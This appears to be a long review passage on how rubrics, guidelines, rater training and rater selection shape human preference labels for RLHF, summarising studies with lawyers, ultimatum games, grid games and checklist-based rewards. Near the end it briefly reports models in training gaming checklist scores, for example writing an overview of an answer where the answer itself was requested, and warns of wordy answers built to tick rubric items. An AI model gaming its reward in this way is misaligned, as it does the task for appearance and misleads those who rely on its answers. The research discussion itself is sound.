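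The raters were 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer saw three answers, one at each level, and either scored them with the rubric or chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs. They couldn't call a pair a tie. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 choices between pairs.

| Measure | Choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
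| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| How often the higher-quality answer won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Choices did better on both measures of quality and took less than half the time. Win rates differed by 12.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6), counting a tie between rubric scores as half a win.

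### Why the correlations differ so much more than the win rates

Part of the reason is that the two measures use different scales. A lawyer who guessed would average a win rate of 50% but a rank correlation of 0. If the win rates were rescaled so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant perfection, they would be 0.34 for choices and 0.08 for rubrics.

Most of the remaining difference comes from pooling. The win rate describes single judgements, but Yang and colleagues combined all the lawyers' judgements on a task before calculating the rank correlation. The lawyers made about 17 choices between each pair of quality levels on each task. If their errors were independent, the majority would be right 93% of the time when each choice had a 66.9% chance of being right, and 64% of the time when each had a 54.2% chance. The actual pooled results were close to these figures, with choices putting the two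 levels in the intended order 91% of the time and average rubric scores 57% of the time.

Small ranking mistakes also lower the rank correlation a lot, because each task has only three levels to rank. Swapping two neighbouring levels reduces it from 1 to 0.5, and reversing the whole order reduces it to −1.

With more lawyers, the correlation for choices would approach 1 even if no individual lawyer improved. More rubric scores would help only if the better answers earned more points on average. Otherwise, the scores would settle on whatever order the rubric produced. The win rates, which show a modest advantage for choices, are therefore more relevant to a developer who can afford only one label per pair.

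### How much of the advantage was length

Across the tasks, excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones, and the higher-quality answer was longer in 99.3% of comparisons. The lawyers can't have chosen the longer answer every time, or they would have picked the higher-quality one about 99% of the time. But length could still have influenced them.

To test this, the researchers took 300 pairs that 12 of the lawyers had already judged, kept the excellent answer in each, and generated a new lower-quality answer that was longer. For example, if the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the intermediate one had 1,000, the new intermediate answer would have about 3,000. The same 12 lawyers then judged the new pairs. The excellent answer had won 70.3% of the original comparisons but won only 43.7% of the new ones.

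Yang and colleagues estimated the contribution of length with a simple model:

win rate before = 50% + Q + L

win rate after = 50% + Q − L

L is the effect of length, and Q is the effect of every other difference between the answers. Solving the equations gives 13.3 points for L and 7.0 for Q. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over guessing. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 94%.

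This doesn't show that the lawyers were biased towards length. A longer legal memo may cover exceptions that a shorter one leaves out, and the extra words may have improved some of the intermediate answers. The model also assumes that being longer helps an excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. Still, lawyers who spend two minutes choosing between long documents may well use length as a shortcut, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts could explain some of the time saved.

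Nobody scored the reversed pairs with the rubrics. If rubric scores had changed less than choices did, that would have supported the claim that rubrics make surface features influence raters less. Without that test, it isn't clear which method would do better on answers of equal length. The model's estimated win rate for choices at equal length is 57.0%, but comparing this with the rubrics' 54.2% would be misleading because the better answers in the rubric scoring were still longer.

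### Whether it was a fair test of rubrics

Harvey's experts wrote the rubrics for the legal tasks, not to detect the differences that the researchers later built in. Even so, in a sample of five rubrics, 67 of the 84 items matched one of the six built-in qualities. Most of these items concerned completeness, so an answer could earn those points by mentioning everything required and still be shallow.

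The criteria did little to separate the three quality levels. When the researchers compared answers from different levels, both answers received the same points on a criterion about three-quarters of the time. The better answer got more points in 13% to 14% of comparisons and fewer in 10% to 12%. The lawyers used much of the available range of total scores, so they weren't giving every answer top marks.

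Removing the penalties improved the human raters' rankings only slightly, but penalties mattered more when the language model GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics. It gave intermediate, good and excellent answers an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points for their merits, which is the intended order, but deducted an average of 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points for their faults. This left the excellent answers with the lowest average, 7.3. Longer answers have more room for mistakes, and these rubrics deducted points for each one. NVIDIA avoids this problem in its guidelines by telling raters to weigh mistakes by their impact instead of counting them.

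More fundamentally, the experiment changed two things at once. Lawyers who used a rubric scored one answer at a time on separate criteria, while the others compared two answers and gave an overall verdict. The comparisons may have done better because comparing is easier than scoring, because an overall verdict includes qualities that the rubric left out, or both. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate these explanations.

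Two more groups would help, one giving each answer an overall score without a rubric and the other comparing two answers with the rubric. The second group would be especially relevant to RLHF, because developers usually want comparisons and have to decide whether to add a rubric. The legal experiment shows that replacing comparisons with rubric scores can lose information, but it doesn't show that giving a rubric to people who are comparing answers does any harm.

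The results by experience don't fit well with the idea that experts recognise qualities they can't put into words. If that were the explanation, the advantage of choices should be largest among the most senior lawyers, but it was smallest among those with at least 20 years' experience, whose win rates were 55.7% for choices and 50.6% for rubrics. There were only seven of them, so the difference may be due to chance. They may also have had a different idea of excellent work from the one in the researchers' instructions.

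### Ticking features and judging the rule

Breaking a judgement into parts can also change how strict people are. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this with four made-up rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. The researchers took 2,000 photographs or comments for each rule and had 20 raters judge every item in each of two conditions.

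In one condition, raters only said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if a rater ticked any of them. In the other, raters read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their verdict. Since the rule depended entirely on the features, the two methods should have given the same answer.

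Raters who ticked features produced more verdicts of violation than raters in the other condition in all four settings. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The differences were often larger for disputed items. Of the meals on which at least 20% of the raters who ticked features disagreed with the rest of that group, 63% received significantly different verdicts in the two conditions.

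One possible explanation is that errors on individual features add up. If a rater wrongly ticks each of three absent features 5% of the time, the item will count as a violation 14% of the time. But this can't explain why raters who judged the rule directly also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. They may have been trying to stay consistent, since a rater who had just found no violation would have little reason to tick a prohibited feature. However, the researchers found no significant difference in verdicts when they asked about the features first, which counts against the consistency explanation.

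Missing context doesn't seem to explain the gap either. Balagopalan and colleagues told another group what the features were for, such as deciding whether clothes were suitable for an office or school, but the gap between ticking features and judging whether the rule was broken remained. They suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when judging a violation because a wrong accusation can hurt someone, while wrongly calling a dog large does not.

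The difference carried over into models. The researchers trained one set of models on the ticked features and another on direct verdicts, then tested both on new items with direct verdicts. In all four settings, models trained on ticked features were less accurate and wrongly classified more items as violations. The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels. Because the test used direct verdicts, it favoured the models trained on them and doesn't prove that those verdicts were right. As in prescriptive labelling generally, a company that wants strict enforcement might prefer the ticked features.

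OpenAI made a similar change when it stopped asking InstructGPT's raters whether an answer was potentially harmful and instead asked about specific kinds of content. On this evidence, the narrower questions may have led raters to flag answers they wouldn't have called harmful. When raters compare two answers, a stricter standard can change their preference only if it affects the answers unequally, as when only one contains something borderline. For example, a rater who has to tick "gives medical advice" may mark down an answer that recommends drinking water for a hangover, even though they would have judged it safe.

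### Who writes the criteria, and when

The quality of the rubric can matter as much as the decision to use one. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,147 pairs of answers and had experts write a rubric for each pair, usually with four to six yes-or-no questions. They then asked two people experienced in judging language models to choose the better answer in 100 of these pairs. Their choices matched the existing preference labels 92.0% of the time when they used the experts' rubrics. With rubrics generated by Google's Gemini model, the figure was 61.0%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

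The difference is large, but only two people took part. They didn't judge any pairs without a rubric, so the test can't show whether the good rubrics helped or the bad ones did harm. The researchers also deliberately kept many pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, and a checklist is most useful for pairs like these. Some of the pairs came from HelpSteer3, whose raters had also used a rubric.

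Zhang and colleagues did test language models without a rubric. Gemini 3 Flash was 56.4% accurate without one, 58.0% with a rubric it had written and 85.3% with a rubric written by experts. It was much better at applying good criteria than at writing them. People may differ, since they might notice what matters without a list.

Zhang and colleagues had the experts write their rubrics from the user's request, without seeing the answers, so that they couldn't tailor the criteria to an answer they liked. This makes the rubric more neutral, but it also makes it harder to anticipate what will matter. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who validates the validators?*, describe a problem they call criteria drift. People need criteria to grade a model's outputs, but grading the outputs helps them work out their criteria. For example, a rater may not realise that repeated apologies are annoying until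 they have read several answers that begin with one.

The rater can't use this discovery if the developer finalizes the rubric at the start, but if raters can change the rubric at any time, their early and late labels will follow different standards. A reasonable compromise is to let raters revise the rubric on a trial batch, then finalize it and have them score that batch again.

In *CoVal*, OpenAI researchers Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked the public for criteria for judging answers. They showed about 1,000 people from 19 countries requests that involve a conflict of values, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Participants ranked four answers to each request, then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. Because they had already read the answers, the criteria they added could include things they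 had noticed only while reading.

The result was about 15,000 usable criteria for 986 requests. Some criteria contradicted each other. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one required the chatbot to avoid religious commentary and another required it to include relevant Islamic context. The researchers therefore released two versions of the dataset, one with all the usable criteria and one with up to four popular and compatible criteria for each request. The shorter lists are easier to apply, but Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that these lists often reflect the dominant views among the participants.

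These criteria only partly accounted for the participants' own rankings. For the original answers, scores based on the full lists put 61% of pairs in the same order as the crowd's combined ranking, and scores based on the short lists did so for 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants may have ranked the answers partly on qualities they couldn't name, which would fit the research on giving reasons. But the ready-made criteria may instead have steered people away from their own concerns, and a single score can't represent a group that disagrees.

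The criteria did better in a follow-up with 982 people and new answers to 140 of the requests. The scores matched the crowd's ranking on 75% of pairs for the full lists and 76% for the short ones. They matched individuals' choices only a little over 60% of the time, partly because a crowd's average is less noisy than one person's choice. Hitzig and colleagues warn against comparing these results directly with the earlier ones, because the answers were different. For each request, people ranked the crowd's original favourite and two rewrites of it. One rewrite was meant to satisfy more of the criteria, so the test partly measured whether people liked that kind of rewriting.

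Four criteria predicted the crowd's ranking as well as a list that averaged about 15. An answer that satisfied every item on a long list would often be far too long. Hitzig and colleagues also warn that training a model to maximise these scores might produce wordy answers that mention each item superficially. A developer who has both rankings and criteria can look for such problems by reading the pairs of answers on which the two disagree. If people keep preferring the lower-scoring answer, the rubric may be missing a criterion or giving too much weight to an existing one.

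## Training and selecting raters to match a standard

A rubric changes labels only if raters apply it, and two raters can read the same criterion differently, so developers train raters and check their work. They give raters practice pairs and then show them the right answers, usually with an explanation. They also write gold-standard items, whose answers they settle in advance, and use them as an entrance test or mix them into the ordinary work. In calibration meetings, raters discuss hard cases until they handle them the same way. Developers stop using raters who disagree too often with the gold-standard answers or with other raters.

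Feedback can work well when a task has right answers. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reports a test of standard quality-control methods on a task in which people drew boxes around objects in images. The only method that improved the work was to use gold-standard items openly and tell people from time to time how accurate they were. Whether a box fits an object can be checked, but a developer who writes a gold-standard item about two condolence notes first has to decide which note is better. A guide from the data-labelling company Appen allows a test question to have several correct answers when responses are subjective. This protects raters with unusual views only if the developer thought of those views when writing the question.

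### Changing answers or changing who gives them

Removing raters can produce the same vote shares as practice and meetings, even though removal changes who is left to answer and the other two change raters' answers. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a short condolence note, 40 prefer a long one, and the answer key lists the short one as better. If a meeting persuades 15 of the 40 to switch, the short note gets 75% of the votes. If the developer dismisses 20 of the 40 instead, the short note gets 60 of the remaining 80 votes, which is also 75%.

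Whether raters switched or left affects the labels on other pairs. The 15 who switched may still judge jokes and medical advice as they did before. The 20 who left no longer rate anything, so if people who like long notes also tend to dislike sarcasm, the remaining raters will be more tolerant of sarcastic answers than the original group. A developer can separate the two effects by keeping everyone's labels from before the training, including those of raters who later left.

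### A game with a known score

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough experiments on changing raters' answers. An RLHF algorithm has to assume some rule by which raters turn what they value into a choice. Researchers usually look for a rule that fits how people already choose, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get raters to follow the rule the algorithm assumes.

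The researchers used a simple game in which a delivery vehicle moves around a grid. Each move loses one point on ordinary road and two on brick. A coin adds one point and a roadblock subtracts one. Reaching the destination adds 50 points and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either ends the game. Participants learned the scoring by playing, then compared pairs of short paths, usually three moves long. The researchers had set the scoring, so they could calculate which path ranked higher under each rule.

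The first rule, partial return, favours the path that collects more points. The second favours the path with less regret, which is the distance from the best play available:

regret = best total from the start − (points collected + best total from where the path ends)

Suppose the vehicle starts four moves from the destination on ordinary road. One path goes three moves towards it and collects −3 points. The next move would earn 50, for a total of 47, which is the best possible, so the regret is 0. Another path goes three moves the wrong way and picks up a coin on its last square, for −2 points. The vehicle is now seven moves away and can finish with 42 at best, so the regret is 5. The second path is therefore better by partial return (−2 against −3) but worse by regret (5 against 0).

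The researchers converted each measure into a probability with the same kind of formula Bradley and Terry used, replacing the hidden score with either points collected or negative regret. They also counted how often people's choices matched the rule.

### Showing, teaching and asking differently

In the first experiment, the researchers showed 39 people each path's partial return and 43 people its regret, while 42 others saw only the paths. They didn't tell anyone to use the numbers. The experiment was meant to test how far people's preferences could be shifted rather than offer a practical method, since a developer who already knew the true score wouldn't need raters.

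The second experiment trained participants, with ten people in each group and 50 pairs per person. Participants practised calculating their group's measure and labelled six pairs without guidance. The researchers then told them to choose by that measure, worked through an example and gave feedback on six more pairs. Finally, they explained how not to choose and gave feedback on another six. In a follow-up, other participants had the same training but then judged paths in a new spaceship game with different scoring.

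The third experiment changed only the question. The comparison group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked a second group which path had "better immediate outcomes", to favour partial return. They asked a third group which path reflected "better decision-making", to favour regret. Each group had nine people.

| Intervention | Target | Choices matching the target, comparison group | Choices matching the target, with the intervention |
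|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the numbers | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

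Showing the numbers and training in the same game clearly moved choices towards both targets. But the researchers also changed the question after training. They asked one group which path had the highest "score so far" (partial return) and the other which had the highest "biggest possible final score" (which gives the same answer as regret when both paths start from the same square). The trained groups were doing a calculation they had just learned, while the comparison group was saying which path it preferred, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the question.

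The statistical tests also overstate the certainty of the results, because they treat the 500 labels in each group as independent when they came from only ten people. If labels from the same person had a correlation of 0.05, the 500 labels would carry about as much information as 145 independent ones.

Regret training had no measurable effect in the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people were tired after learning two games and a difficult calculation. People trained on regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained on partial return (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale of difficulty), and rated themselves worse at calculating the measure they had been taught. Regret training also had less room to improve choices, since 73% of the comparison group's choices already matched regret.

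Rewording the question had a modest effect for partial return and no detectable effect for regret. The researchers then added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. Asking raters which path they would "prefer to start with" was meant to make them value good outcomes, even lucky ones. Instead, it made their choices fit regret significantly better and barely changed how well they fitted the intended target. Each group had only ten people, but the result is a warning that raters may not interpret a guideline as its writer intended.

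### Good rule-following and poor rewards

The researchers then learned a scoring system from each set of labels, worked out the best play under it and scored that play by the game's real rules. Scores ran from 0 for random moves to 1 for perfect play, and the researchers called anything above 0.9 near-optimal.

Labels from people trained on regret led to near-optimal play more often than the comparison group's labels. Labels from people trained on partial return did worse than the comparison group's, even though those people followed their rule well and the learning algorithm assumed the same rule.

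The likely reason is that people judged too few pairs in which one path reached the destination early, since most of the paths came from random moves. Adding the same amount to the reward for every move doesn't change which of two three-move paths earns more, but it can change the best way to play. If every move earned two extra points, a move on ordinary road would gain a point instead of losing one, and the vehicle would do best by driving around for ever. Under partial return, the algorithm needs pairs with an early finish to rule this out. When the researchers added 50 such pairs, with labels generated by the partial-return rule, near-optimal play became more common for every group.

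So a developer can get raters to follow a rule perfectly and still end up with a worse reward model, if the rule doesn't draw out the information the algorithm needs. Regret labels avoid the problem here because they account for what happens after the path ends.

The learned rewards improved for most of the other interventions, including regret training followed by the new game, even though the labels in that case had moved no closer to regret. This mismatch suggests that some of the differences in learned rewards were due to chance. The researchers judged these comparisons by looking at graphs and did not test them statistically.

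### Whether the preference itself changed

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. On this view, participants value coins, sheep and the destination as before and have only learned a new way to turn those values into a choice.

People trained on partial return learned to choose differently, not just to understand the game's scoring better. Their labels fitted regret worse than the comparison group's did, whereas a better understanding of the scoring should have improved the fit to both partial return and regret. The effect of regret training is less clear, because it seems to have slightly improved the fit to partial return as well.

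But the researchers told participants what a coin was worth. The experiment shows that people can apply different rules to assigned values. The researchers didn't measure participants' own values, so the experiment can't show whether the same training would change them.

The participants' answers also suggest that "expression" is too mild a word. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained on regret averaged 6.3 and people trained on partial return averaged 4.2. The partial-return group often followed a rule they didn't believe in, so their labels are good evidence of how many points each path earned but not of which path they thought was better.

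Even the partial check is impossible for open-ended answers. Nobody gives raters a table of points for warmth and tact, so a developer can't calculate whether a long or a short condolence note better fits a rater's values. If a rater switches from the long note to the short one after training, the label will be the same whether the training helped them express an existing preference, gave them a new one, or taught them which answer the developer wants. If the rater had no settled preference beforehand, there was no existing preference for the training to preserve.

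The difference between the two rules matters little for most chatbot training today, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge. A rater normally judges a complete answer, with no later moves to consider. The difference should matter more for AI agents that work through long tasks. A rater comparing the first ten minutes of two attempts to fix a program could favor the one that has fixed more so far or the one that has started more sensibly, and a guideline would have to specify which.

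### Knowing that a label will train an AI

Raters may also change their answers just because they know what the labels are for. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. After a rejection, neither player gets anything.

In the first experiment, 213 people each accepted or rejected 24 offers of between $1 and $6, supposedly from a mixture of people and AI systems. The researchers told 110 of them that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session. These people rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the other 103 did, but responded to higher offers in about the same way. In a second experiment, people behaved similarly when only strangers would face the AI, so they weren't just trying to get better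 offers for themselves.

The stakes were low, since participants received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round and rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents. Still, RLHF raters give up nothing when they vote for the behaviour they want an AI to learn. The group training the AI also saw a picture of a webcam as a reminder, and some people may have acted more fairly because they felt watched.

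The effect can persist after the task ends. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). People who had trained an AI kept behaving differently in a second session, even though the researchers had told them that their responses would no longer train anything. A rater who moves from labelling training data to testing the finished model might also keep old habits.

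In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), the same researchers raised the financial cost of rejecting unfair offers. Some participants trained an AI that would later respond to offers from them or from others. Accepting low offers would earn them money immediately and could teach the AI to accept low offers from them in future. They still rejected unfair offers, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they relied more on intuition than on calculation.

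It isn't obvious whether a developer should want raters to vote for the answers they enjoy or the answers they think a chatbot should give. Someone who would enjoy a flattering answer may still vote against it because they don't want chatbots to flatter people. Their vote is then a better measure of how they think chatbots should behave than of what they enjoy. Raters who are asked only "Which is better?" have to decide whether that means the answer they would rather receive or the answer the AI should learn to give.

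### Beliefs about what the AI can do

The best behaviour to reward can also depend on how capable the AI is. For example, a narrow road along a cliff may be the best route for an excellent driver but a terrible one for a learner. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether raters take this into account.

Participants compared 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. The car drove legally in every video, but in one video of each pair it drove faster and left less room for error. Beforehand, one group watched the car overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no introductory video. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious driving more often than those who had seen the safe overtaking (p = 0.015). The researchers call the effect small, and neither of these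 groups differed significantly from the third.

That comparison rests on a heavily filtered sample. The researchers recruited 259 people and kept 146. They removed anyone who didn't both strongly prefer the good driving in two obvious test pairs and say they were extremely confident about it. They then balanced the groups at 46 people each and used only answers given with extreme confidence. Requiring extreme confidence may have excluded careful people who avoid the ends of a scale.

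In a separate simulation, Dandekar and colleagues generated labels from raters with different beliefs about how randomly an agent moved as it crossed a grid near a cliff. When the agent chose a random move half the time, labels from raters who assumed it had perfect control led to an average score of −8.45, compared with −7.36 for raters who assumed the right amount of randomness. But when only one move in ten was random, labels from raters who assumed perfect control led to the higher score, 3.11 compared with 1.47 for raters who assumed the right amount.

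A rater who thinks a chatbot is bad at arithmetic may similarly prefer an answer that tells the user to check with a pharmacist over one that calculates a dose, even if both are correct. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about the AI's known limits or showing them its current behaviour. That seems sensible, but the examples a developer chooses, such as a selection of the model's best work, will then affect the verdicts as an instruction would.

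### Who passes the tests

Researchers who train raters usually select them as well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed people who scored too low on a quiz about the game, or who ever preferred a path that hit a sheep to one that didn't. They removed 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the rewording experiment, and recruited replacements. In the training experiment, they removed nine of 19 people from both the comparison group and the partial-return group, but only one of 11 from the regret group. Learning about regret may have helped people understand the game, but because the removals were uneven, the remaining groups were no longer a random split of the people who started.

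In the game, preferring to hit a sheep is a mistake by rules everyone has learned. The same kind of test is riskier when the answer key contains an opinion. For example, a test might have ten gold-standard items and a pass mark of seven. Raters who share the developer's outlook give the expected answer 90% of the time on every item. Raters from another community do equally well on seven items, but they see the other three differently and give the expected answer only 30% of the time. About 99% of the first group would pass, compared with 75% of the second.

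If raters had to pass a similar test every week, about 95% of the first group would still be working after four weeks, compared with 32% of the second. If the second group made up 20% of the raters at the start, it would then make up about 8%. The developer would see only that the remaining raters were doing well on the tests.

*Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (2019) examined a set of comments labelled for toxicity by raters who had passed ten gold-standard questions and some consistency checks. It distinguishes three kinds of raters whose labels differ from the majority's: spammers, people who make occasional mistakes, and people who interpret the comments differently. It recommends that developers filter out the first two and keep the third. But *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites a 2023 study by Kapania and colleagues in which practitioners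 couldn't tell minority opinions from noise. It adds that the rater whose labels are furthest from the average may belong to the community a comment is about and understand the comment better than everyone else.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested whether common filters can separate spammers from genuine participants. They needed data that still included known spammers, and only two of the 22 datasets they considered were suitable. In one, 123 people had judged the safety of 350 items, and the original researchers had classed 19 of them as spammers. In the other, 207 workers had answered 16 questions about their experience of online work, and 40 counted as spammers. Fleisig and colleagues ranked everyone using three methods, removed the lowest-ranked people a few at a time, and compared the remaining answers with those of all the genuine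 participants.

On the safety data, two of the methods were useful at first, and they worked best when they removed only the lowest-ranked 2% to 4% of raters, or about two to five people. On the survey of workers, no method classified people more accurately than keeping everyone would have, so wherever the researchers drew the line, at least half of the people they removed were genuine. All the methods eventually moved the average answer away from that of the genuine participants, and they generally reduced the variety of answers too. Based on this kind of evidence, Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters.

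The filters failed partly because they are generally designed to catch spammers who answer at random. Most of the spammers in these data answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer over and over. Suppose honest raters each call 70% of answers safe, independently of one another. Two of them will agree 58% of the time, but someone who clicks "safe" every time without reading will agree with each of them 70% of the time, and so look like the best rater in the group.

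Both datasets contain ratings and survey answers rather than comparisons of chatbot replies, and the original researchers may have misclassified some of the supposed spammers. The mechanism should still apply to preference labels wherever raters really disagree. It also gives another reason to doubt filters that choose raters by how they label, like the one that reportedly flipped 18.6% of the harm verdicts in PluriHarms.

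Strict selection can also produce agreement without accuracy on tasks that have better and worse answers. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) screened 200 people on Mechanical Turk to find those who could judge summaries reliably. They removed 62 for failing an attention check and another 112 for making more than one mistake, judged by the researchers' own ratings. Of the 26 who passed, only 12 finished about an hour of further work. These 12 agreed with each other more than three researchers did on the same task. But on part of the data, their judgements matched experts' less well than expected, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the raters needed more training in correctness. InstructGPT's developers also screened raters for agreement with researchers, so high agreement among the people who passed is little evidence of how anyone else would have judged.

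Developers have reasons to select raters strictly even when they want a range of views. One dataset creator interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) said that majority voting can "squash or stifle diverse opinions". Yet academic reviewers may still ask for agreement figures and treat low ones as a sign of bad data.

It is safer to limit gold-standard items to questions with one defensible answer, such as whether a reply gives the wrong date. The developer can catch spammers by other signs, such as impossibly fast work. For matters of taste, the developer could show raters the preferred answer and its reasons without making their jobs depend on agreeing, and record who still disagrees. If most of those who disagree come from one community, the developer should reconsider the answer key before removing anyone.

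## What a reward model learns from instructed labels

A reward model learns the weight that raters give to each quality of an answer, including any shift that an instruction caused. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) observes that many developers often don't tell raters what to consider, particularly when the raters are experts, and instead expect the reward model to learn the criteria from the verdicts.

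### An illustration: choosing the best of 16 answers

The numbers in this example come from invented assumptions. A chatbot writes 16 replies to someone whose dog has just died, and the developer sends the one that the reward model scores highest. The true value of a reply is x + t, where x is a quality that raters can put into words, such as how much practical advice the reply contains, and t is a tacit one, such as how kind it sounds. Across replies, x and t each follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The reward model has learned the raters' scoring rule without error.

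The highest of 16 draws from such a curve averages 1.77. Choosing the reply with the highest score therefore changes any quality q, on average, by

gain in q = 1.77 × covariance(q, score) / standard deviation of the score

| What the score counts | Gain in x | Gain in t | Gain in true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x and t independent* | | | |
| Both equally | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 70% x, 30% t | 1.62 | 0.70 | 2.32 |
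| x alone | 1.77 | 0 | 1.77 |
| *x and t trade off (correlation −0.5)* | | | |
| Both equally | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.77 |
| 70% x, 30% t | 1.60 | −0.15 | 1.45 |
| x alone | 1.77 | −0.88 | 0.88 |

If x and kindness are independent, a score based on x alone gives up some of the possible gain, but the chosen reply is still as kind as the average one. If they trade off, perhaps because a long list of advice sounds like a leaflet, the chosen reply is less kind than average. A moderate shift in weight toward x does much less damage. Even when the two trade off, kindness falls below average only if x carries more than two-thirds of the weight.

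Choosing from more replies increases the loss in t. The reply with the highest x out of 1,000 would be 3.24 points above average on x and, with the same trade-off, 1.62 points below average on t. Training can also push a model a long way towards whatever the score rewards, though it isn't the same as picking from a fixed batch.

This assumes that t is worth having. Suppose instead that t is a bias, such as a liking for flattery, that true value is x alone, and that the two are independent. Raters who respond to both would produce a score that gains only 1.25 in true value, and an instruction that made them ignore t would raise the gain to 1.77. The same instruction changes the labels in the same way whether t is valuable or a bias, so the developer has to know what t is to tell whether the instruction helps.

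### Training with rubrics and checklists

In most experiments on training with rubrics, a language model replaces the human rater. It checks an answer against the rubric, and the result serves as the reward. These experiments show what happens when a rubric becomes the target of training, but not how people respond to one.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on medical and science questions. For each question, a stronger model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items, usually working from a reference answer. On HealthBench, the best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's plain 1–10 scores. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7%. This second result is smaller but arguably more convincing,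 because marking multiple-choice answers doesn't require a rubric.

A follow-up experiment suggests where the gain came from.

| What the judge used to score answers in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Its own opinion | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

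Showing the judge a reference answer accounts for about 8 of the 12 points between the top and bottom rows, and turning that answer into a list accounts for the other 4. So most of the benefit came from telling the judge what a good answer contains. A single generic rubric, used for every question, did poorly because it missed what each question specifically required. Letting the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall score worked better than adding up scores for each item.

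Gunjal and colleagues then tested how often judges scored practitioner-approved answers above altered versions of the same answers. Rubrics improved accuracy for judges of every size, and small judges gained the most. Deliberate alterations like these favour any rater who has a rubric, but the pattern is plausible for people too, since a novice has more to learn from a good rubric than a specialist does.

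In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) created a separate checklist for each of 130,000 user requests. They generated answers of varying quality and had a language model list the ways an answer could fail, with a weight for each. A judge model then scored pairs of answers on every item, using small programs for tasks like counting commas, and the answer with the higher weighted average won. They trained a model on the winning and losing answers.

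Scoring answers with a checklist was the only method tested that improved results on all five benchmarks. On InFoBench, which tests detailed instructions, the score rose from 78.1 to 84.1. When the same judge scored answers without a checklist, it fell to 76.1. Skywork, a leading conventional reward model, did better in open conversation, raising the score on the AlpacaEval benchmark from 33.5 to 44.8, while checklists raised it only to 36.2. Checklists seem to help most when the user has asked for several specific things.

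The checklist scores predicted preference labels less accurately than conventional reward models did. On the harder chat comparisons in RewardBench, they picked the preferred answer 80.7% of the time, compared with 89.9% for the Skywork reward model. A scoring method can therefore match existing labels less well and still train a model that follows instructions better. This is a reason not to judge instructions to raters only by how well a reward model predicts the resulting labels.

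In early runs, models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. Viswanathan and colleagues responded by adding to every checklist a requirement that most raters would never need to be told: the response must address the request directly, without unnecessary material, and in a suitable tone. They gave this item the maximum weight.

### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

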